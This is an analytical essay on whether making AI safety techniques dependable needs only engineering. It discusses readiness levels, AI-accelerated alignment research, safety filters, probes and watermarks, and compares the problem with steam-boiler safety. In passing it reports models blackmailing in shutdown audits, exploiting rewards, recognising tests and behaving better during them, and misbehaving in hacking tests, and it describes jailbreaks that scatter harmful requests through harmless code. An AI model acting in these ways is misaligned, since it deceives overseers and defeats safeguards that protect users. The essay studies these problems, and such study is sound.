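Engineers have a more detailed way to describe how far a technology has got. NASA developed a scale of technology readiness levels for spacecraft, and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) adapted it in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. Their scale has ten levels:

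| Levels | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Develops the idea and shows that it works in a simplified setting |
| 3–4 | Rewrites the research code properly and tries the method on real data |
| 5 | Hands the work from researchers to a product team |
| 6–7 | Makes the method robust and connects it to the rest of the product |
| 8 | Tests the complete system, for example by running it in the background on live traffic |
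| 9 | Deploys the system and monitors it |

Reviewers check the work before it moves up a level. Projects can also move down, sometimes by routes planned into the scale, such as from level 9 to level 4 when a deployed system needs a substantial change. This suits machine learning, where new data can reveal that an early assumption was wrong.

Constitutional classifiers have gone from first demonstration to dependable use at least once. The 2024 prototype reached about level 4, and a revised version was at level 9 by the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The later redesign started again at about level 4, and it ran in the background on live traffic for a month as a level 8 test. When Anthropic widened the filters for Claude Fable 5, it launched the new biology part without narrowing it first, so that part was less ready than the original filter. Rating the whole system level 9 because an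 earlier filter had been in service for a year would have hidden that difference.

The scale is more useful for finding where a technique is stuck than for judging whether to trust it, because level 9 means that a system is in use and being monitored. The reliability lag, as defined here, begins at that point.

### Can AI do the work faster?

If the wait is mostly research and programming, AI should shorten it. The best evidence on the pace of research comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

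The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

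A separate, more speculative calculation by a METR researcher points the same way. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubled pace as evidence that a shortage of computers for experiments hasn't yet held research back, though he thinks it still could.

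All of this concerns making models more capable. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). So nobody outside the company can say whether its safety research has sped up as much.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property, is a more direct example. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes Claude writing machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. These proofs are more limited than seL4's because they cover selected properties, such as freedom from memory errors on inputs up to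 a set size. But a checked proof holds against every attack it covers, including ones nobody has thought of, so such proofs could shorten the reliability lag as well as the adoption lag.

Formal verification applies to the ordinary software around a model, such as the isolated environments in which developers test agents. Nobody knows how to state "never helps with a weapon" precisely enough to prove that a language model meets it. A proof that an isolation program is correct wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, because someone had left the internet connection open.

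### From small models to production

Anthropic has tested directly whether AI can invent safety methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

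(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60% and the student could score 80% with perfect teaching, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After another five days and about $18,000, the AI researchers had recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, neither of which they had practised on. Their second-best method made the programming results worse.

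Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, which was not statistically significant. The company's summary calls this method the most effective, but the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it as one of the top performers and lists it at 78%, well below the best. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the student's own preferences between answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for the preferences too crudely, since they only had the model choose between "A" and "B" in a single token.

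One method's failure to transfer is weak evidence that AI can't shorten the lag, and a later study had more success. In August, Anthropic reported that AI systems doing research had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the best AI method did better on all seven, though the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

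The same study included a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of the more than 50 solutions it tried used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

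That is a striking result for two and a half days' work, but the comparison probably overstates it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, explains that the 65% is a score on Petri, the automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for. The best of 50 attempts at a test will usually look better than it is. In the small-model experiments, by contrast, Petri was a separate check.

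The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, which a real model would go through. Their check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Small models' scores on following precise instructions fell with all ten methods, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five cases.

Together, the two studies suggest that AI can greatly shorten the search for a method when a good automatic test already exists. It can run hundreds of attempts at about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. Deciding what to test is harder to speed up. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt takes much longer to judge. They conclude that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where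 feedback is easier to get.

### Faster models, shorter-lived safeguards

Suppose a new safeguard needs six months of research and engineering, then six months of real traffic and attacks to establish its failure rate. Doubling the speed of the research and engineering would cut the total from twelve months to nine. If AI did that work instantly, the total would still be six months. Simulated traffic and automated attackers can replace some of the time spent on real traffic, but they can't show what real attackers will invent after the launch.

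Faster research also produces new models sooner. If developers need *r* months to rebuild and recheck a safeguard for each new model, and release a model every *m* months, the evidence for the safeguard is current for a fraction 1 − *r*/*m* of the time. If the work takes four months and a new model comes out each year, that fraction is two thirds. With a new model every six months it falls to one third, and with one every four months the evidence is never current. To keep the fraction at two thirds on a six-month cycle, developers would have to finish the work in two months, which means speeding it up by the same factor as their releases.

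Real release cycles can be even shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. At that pace, a developer that rechecks its safeguards before each release has only weeks to do it. It could instead delay the model until the safeguards are ready, but it would lose some of the speed that AI has provided.

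## Is it true that only engineering remains?

The claim that only engineering remains after a first demonstration is largely right about getting a safety technique into a product, because a competent team could usually have listed most of the technical work needed before first use. It is mostly wrong about making the technique dependable, which depends mostly on discoveries that nobody has made, such as how to stop attackers who adapt. The claim is weaker still for future AI systems that could defeat their own safeguards, because developers might not get the chance to correct their mistakes.

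### Who comes close to making the claim?

The strongest form of the claim is that a first demonstration settles the scientific question of whether a method can work, so only building, testing and tuning remain. How long that takes would then depend on money and staff. None of the best-known optimists claims quite this much, but three come close.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single "magic" insight will make AI safe. He expects it to take many layers of defence, and infrastructure that companies have to build in advance. Finding software flaws faster, for example, is little use without a system for delivering signed updates. Good practice also spreads slowly. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that files are genuine, in 1996, and many systems still used it in 2020. But Barak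 also wants AI systems to follow their written rules as reliably as the stakes require, even when an attacker supplies part of the input, and he says nobody knows how to do this yet.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI with jet aircraft in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*. He said airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. But LeCun also said nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system, and he proposed hard-wiring objectives into a new kind of AI. The engineering he described would therefore start from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

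Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has the most direct evidence. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes automated audits in which one model puts another in a situation that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges the response. Claude's results improved greatly over six months of 2025. Anthropic added example answers, new training prompts and artificial data for its reward models, and harmful behaviour such as blackmail fell to almost zero in these tests. Leike's main lesson is that simple measures work very well, but he calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

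Audits can miss problems even under easy conditions. Anthropic later found that its audits had not revealed how badly Claude models could behave in hacking tests that were accidentally connected to the internet.

### What do the critics say is missing?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thinks AI safety still lacks a science of how artificial minds work. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argues that without one, regulators can't distinguish real safety methods from ones that only look good. Even a theory that fits every laboratory result may fail in new conditions. His example is Newton's mechanics, which works for putting a satellite into orbit but not for sending a probe to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight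 error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more positive about current models, most of which he considers fairly well aligned. He expects developers to manage if they only have to train away faults they can detect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he worries that they have met only the easy versions of the hard problems. Developers have so far been able to detect misaligned models, often because the models wrote out their intentions. Companies had also done little training on tasks that reward a model for gaining resources and influence, such as running a business over a long period. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that such training would cause a catastrophic problem, and it was still his main concern in late 2025.

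Some researchers have become much less worried. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 news report in Transformer, describes one who left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Another, David Dalrymple, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the magazine or had written that the hardest part, overseeing systems much smarter than people, is still ahead. The optimists and critics therefore agree fairly closely on the limits of today's evidence, and disagree more about how hard the remaining work will be.

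### A test for the claim

One test of this claim is whether a competent team could have listed the remaining steps when researchers first demonstrated each technique covered here. A step counts only if the team had a method for it and a reason to expect the method to succeed. Otherwise, every technique would pass, because a team could always list a step such as "make it resist attacks".

The table sorts the main obstacles into *known work*, which such a team could have listed; *discoveries*, which nobody had made at the time; and *decisions*, which people had to make or agree on.

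| Technique | Obstacle | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Careless or confused labellers | Known work | Other fields already trained raters and checked their work |
| Safety filters | Computing cost | Known work | Engineers already put cheap classifiers in front of costly ones |
| Safety filters | Refusals of harmless requests | Known work | Developers could rewrite the rules and retrain the filter |
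| Safety filters | Attacks split between request and answer | Known work (disputed) | The existing input filter could read both |
| Activation probes | Long prompts | Known work (disputed) | Older text classifiers had dealt with a similar problem |
| Activation probes | New versions of the model | Known work | Retraining a probe is routine |
| Text watermarks | Lower text quality | Known work | Scott Aaronson had already proposed a solution |
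| Several | Tests left online, graders that saw reasoning | Known work | Routine checks would have found both faults |
| Human feedback | No general-purpose language model in 2017 | Discovery (disputed) | Nobody knew how to build one |
| Human feedback | Faults that raters and reward models overlook | Discovery | Every known score has blind spots |
| Adversarial training | No definition of a small change to text | Discovery | Developers can only sample the possible attacks |
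| Adversarial training, filters, probes | Attackers who adapt | Discovery | No known method keeps failures below a stated rate |
| Interpretability | Concepts spread over many neurons | Discovery | Sparse autoencoders, a partial answer, came three years later |
| Text watermarks | Rewording and translation | Discovery | Translation removes the pattern, and there may be no solution |
| Debate | Verdicts that nobody can check | Discovery | The hardest questions have no known answers to compare with |
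| Differential privacy | Much weaker chat models | Discovery | No known method gives the guarantee at a small cost in ability |
| Several | Models that recognise tests | Discovery | Nobody can reliably correct a score for it |
| Safety filters | Requests that only some people should make | Decision | Someone has to decide whom to trust |
| Text watermarks | Rivals that leave text unmarked | Decision | No company gained by going first |
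| Text watermarks | A separate detector for each company | Decision | Companies would have to agree on a shared one |
| Several | Evidence that outsiders can't see | Decision | Companies choose what to disclose |

Which obstacles remain is more informative than the totals (eight, nine and four), which depend on how finely the obstacles are divided. Companies have finished or greatly reduced most of the known work, although a new model or a careless mistake can bring some of it back. Researchers have made one of the nine discoveries, the general-purpose language model, and part of another, the sparse autoencoder.

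Work that people already knew how to do also tended to delay a technique's first use, while missing discoveries mostly affect techniques already in use. Watermarking is an exception because OpenAI's first use waited for a decision. Debate is another because it has not yet made it into a product.

Hindsight makes this sorting less certain, since a solution looks obvious once someone has published it. The best protection is to ask whether the method existed before the obstacle appeared, and for two entries it clearly did. Aaronson described his watermark in 2022, before the first published demonstration, and Kramár and colleagues trace the practice of chaining low-compute and high-compute classifiers to 2001.

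### The disputed entries

Long prompts are the hardest entry to classify. The simplest probe in the Gemini study missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but nearly all of those in long ones, which makes the method look as if it has stopped working. But Kramár and colleagues call training on long prompts an engineering challenge. Their solution was to score short stretches of text and take the highest result. They point out that this has precedents in text classifiers from 2011 and 2014, so a well-read team could have put it on the list.

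Finding a good probe design was ordinary engineering, even if nobody could have named the winning design beforehand. The Gemini team found one by trying variations on known parts, and an automated search did about as well. The argument for calling it a discovery is that someone had to find a good combination, because ready-made solutions didn't work well. Earlier researchers had proposed a probe with a moving average for this problem, but although it missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. The best design had a typical weighted error of 2.5%, against 6.4% for the simplest probe. This gain was about 13 times as large as the typical gain from training one design 100 times and keeping the best result.

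Attacks on Anthropic's early filters raise a different difficulty, because nobody had listed them in advance. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless computer code, or have the model answer in riddles that meant nothing without the question. Once testers had found these attacks, the repair was simple. Anthropic had its existing type of input filter, which needed no special training, read the answer as well.

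Attacking a system and repairing what breaks is a known method, but nobody has shown that the process ever finishes. Against the old filters, testers found four jailbreaks that drew reasonably detailed answers to all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the repaired version they found one, which took 100 hours. The repair clearly helped, but it gave no reason to expect that further rounds would bring failures below a chosen rate and keep them there. Kramár and colleagues cite research arguing that stopping adaptive attacks on language models may be impossible. Stopping attackers in general therefore needs a discovery, even though the repair for split attacks counts as known work.

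The third dispute is about what counts as part of a technique. In 2017 nobody could have listed the steps to a model like GPT-3, but a defender of the claim can reasonably reply that the language model was a separate invention and that human feedback was only delayed until it existed. If we count from 2019, the claim describes the adoption of human feedback quite well, but it still doesn't explain why models keep learning to exploit their rewards.

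### Which obstacles recur?

Adaptive attackers are a problem for almost every technique that has to withstand misuse. They defeat adversarial training, filters and probes, and rewording a text to remove its watermark is a similar attack.

It is nearly as common for a measurement to have the same blind spots as the thing it measures. Human raters reward answers that look right during training, and the same raters may then judge whether the training worked. When a model mistakenly reasoned that its targets were simulated, Anthropic's monitor accepted that reasoning. Debate would rely on a judge who can't check the answer.

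New models and computing costs also affect most techniques, but developers know how to deal with both, though doing so costs money. Other obstacles are narrower. Averaging over long prompts matters only for probes, and the lack of a competitive reward for going first was most serious for watermarks. A general way to measure behaviour that a model can't anticipate would probably do more for safety than perfecting any one method, since it would help with human feedback, monitoring and pre-release tests.

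### Hasn't engineering always included discovery?

Engineers could fairly object that this test defines engineering too narrowly. In 1901 the Wright brothers concluded that the published data on wings were wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 shapes. Most people would call this work engineering, even though it led to discoveries.

Steam power also supports the objection. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a history of exploding pressure vessels, explains that manufacturers built high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood them, and that for decades designers and operators learned largely from accidents. According to the historian Eugene Ferguson, nobody clearly understood the thermodynamics of the steam engine until around 1860, about 150 years after the first practical engines. He adds that those engines depended on earlier scientific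 work on atmospheric pressure, so theory sometimes came first.

A commenter on Soares's essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, disputes the comparison with flight, arguing that AI developers know far less about their systems than the Wrights knew about wings. The commenter likens modern machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine, which had useful rules but could explain and predict little. This is somewhat too harsh for 2026. Researchers can trace some steps inside a model, and OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave are usually right to within a factor of two. But these methods still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained.

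The objection is right that "engineering" can include discovery. But if the word covers every discovery made along the way, the claim that only engineering remains is true by definition and doesn't help anyone plan. People who make the claim usually mean that enough time and money will finish the job. That is true of work people already know how to do, but a missing discovery may take a month or never come.

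*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay on an online forum, illustrates the difference. It estimates that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It estimates that all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took over three million person-years. The Moon programme needed hundreds of times more work but succeeded, partly because the US government could speed it up by hiring more people.

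### What did it take to make steam engines safe?

That essay takes up a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, now at Anthropic. The scale runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". "Steam engine" sounds easy to modern readers, so the essay's author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how much work went into making steam engines safe:

| Period | Work | Estimated person-years |
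|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | Early inventors' work on safety | 100–300 |
| 1820–1880 | Thermodynamics | 500–1,200 |
| 1850–1900 | Safety research and codes | 2,000–8,000 |
| 1855–1900 | Boiler inspection | 10,000–20,000 |
| 1700–1900 | Stated total | 15,000–30,000 |

The essay then estimates that AI safety has received 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work so far. Steam safety reached that total sometime between about 1870 and 1900, when its outline was clear or the job was nearly done. Few researchers would say the same of AI safety, so the essay concludes that AI safety is probably harder than steam safety, though probably easier than Apollo. The essay's guess is that AI safety work is 10–20% complete.

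These figures give only a rough sense of scale. The largest row doesn't match the model's notes, which list 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, or 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The lower figure in the table may allow for fewer inspectors in the early years, but that isn't in the notes. The AI safety figures are also uncertain. With similar instructions, Claude's highest estimate was about 12,000 person-years and ChatGPT's was about 26,000, and the essay's author could not find a clear reason for the difference.

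The end date is too early as well. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that the United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890 and that they were not much safer than before. More than 2,000 had exploded in ASME's first decade, or about 200 a year, which is at least 1 boiler in 500 each year. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people. ASME's *Engineering History* dates the state's boiler rules to 1908 and ASME's own boiler code to 1915. Making boilers safe therefore took longer than the estimate allows, and probably took more work.

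The comparison also counts different kinds of work, which the essay doesn't discuss. Inspectors make up about two thirds of the steam total, and they mostly applied safety rules rather than developing them, while the AI figure counts mainly researchers. Without the inspectors, the steam estimate falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, which AI safety may already have passed. This strengthens the essay's conclusion that AI safety is the harder problem, but it also shows how much the result depends on who is counted.

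Steam safety, the standard example of an easy problem, took about two centuries and faced three kinds of obstacle. It needed better valves and tested materials, which was work that people knew how to do for much of that time. It also needed the discovery of thermodynamics. Finally, it needed inspections and laws, and Massachusetts passed its law only after a disaster.

### What if mistakes can't be corrected?

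Boilers and aircraft became safe by trial and error. That works only if people notice a failure, survive it and can change the design afterwards.

Today's AI mostly meets these conditions. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days, and Anthropic replaced a filter within weeks. Attackers still get through. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) reported universal jailbreaks that worked every time on leading models after less than a week of testing. But so far, developers have been able to respond. For the models of 2026, the claim is roughly right about many everyday faults and wrong about resistance to attack. Correcting a mistake also doesn't help those it has already harmed, as Hugging Face found in July.

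A system that could defeat its safeguards might break all three conditions. Hubinger argues that developers would struggle to notice failures, because they could no longer judge the system's work by reading it. Soares argues that they might not get a second attempt. He compares the problem to testing a candidate for dictator by letting him act as dictator of a small town. Good behaviour there would prove little, because the townspeople could still stop him and commanding an army would tempt him differently.

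LeCun rejects the idea that everything depends on one attempt. In a statement quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he accepts that slight errors "may hurt some people", as they did with cars and aircraft, but not that they could wipe out humanity. He expects developers to test such systems first, as they would a new jet. Barak is hopeful because the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to others, so well-behaved systems with more computing power could contain it. The researcher who left his job adds that progress has been smooth and expensive, so no single model is likely to gain a decisive lead.

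These are serious arguments, but they mostly concern whether the world would survive a failure, and they don't supply the missing techniques. A system able to defeat its safeguards would be an adaptive attacker and, unlike a jet, would recognise tests and could behave better during them. Solving either problem still requires new discoveries, even for today's models. The claim that only engineering remains therefore fails for such systems, even if LeCun and Barak are right that humanity would survive the mistakes.

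Leike answers that people don't have to solve this themselves. They need to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, which could then work out how to align its more capable successors. People could check this AI because its work would be at their own level. Hubinger supports this plan but thinks people will still have to do much of the hard research, partly because the AI doing the research must itself be aligned and partly because there may not be enough time. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) sets out four steps and expects three of them to need significant scientific progress, which he also hopes AI will speed up.

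Leike says his own plan is missing one discovery. His team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and doesn't know why. Alignment research is such a task. He thinks researchers can get around this by concentrating on the parts they can measure and by having models replicate each other's most interesting findings. A comment under his post points out that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human science corrects itself because different groups make different ones.

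If developers can't learn from failures in the real system, they have to learn from failures elsewhere. Hubinger proposes practising on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned in ways they can measure. A developer would use a training method on a powerful system only after it had worked on many of these models. This is probably the closest available substitute for trial and error. How much success on these models can prove depends on whether the planted faults resemble the ones that arise by themselves, and nobody can check that for systems that don't exist yet.
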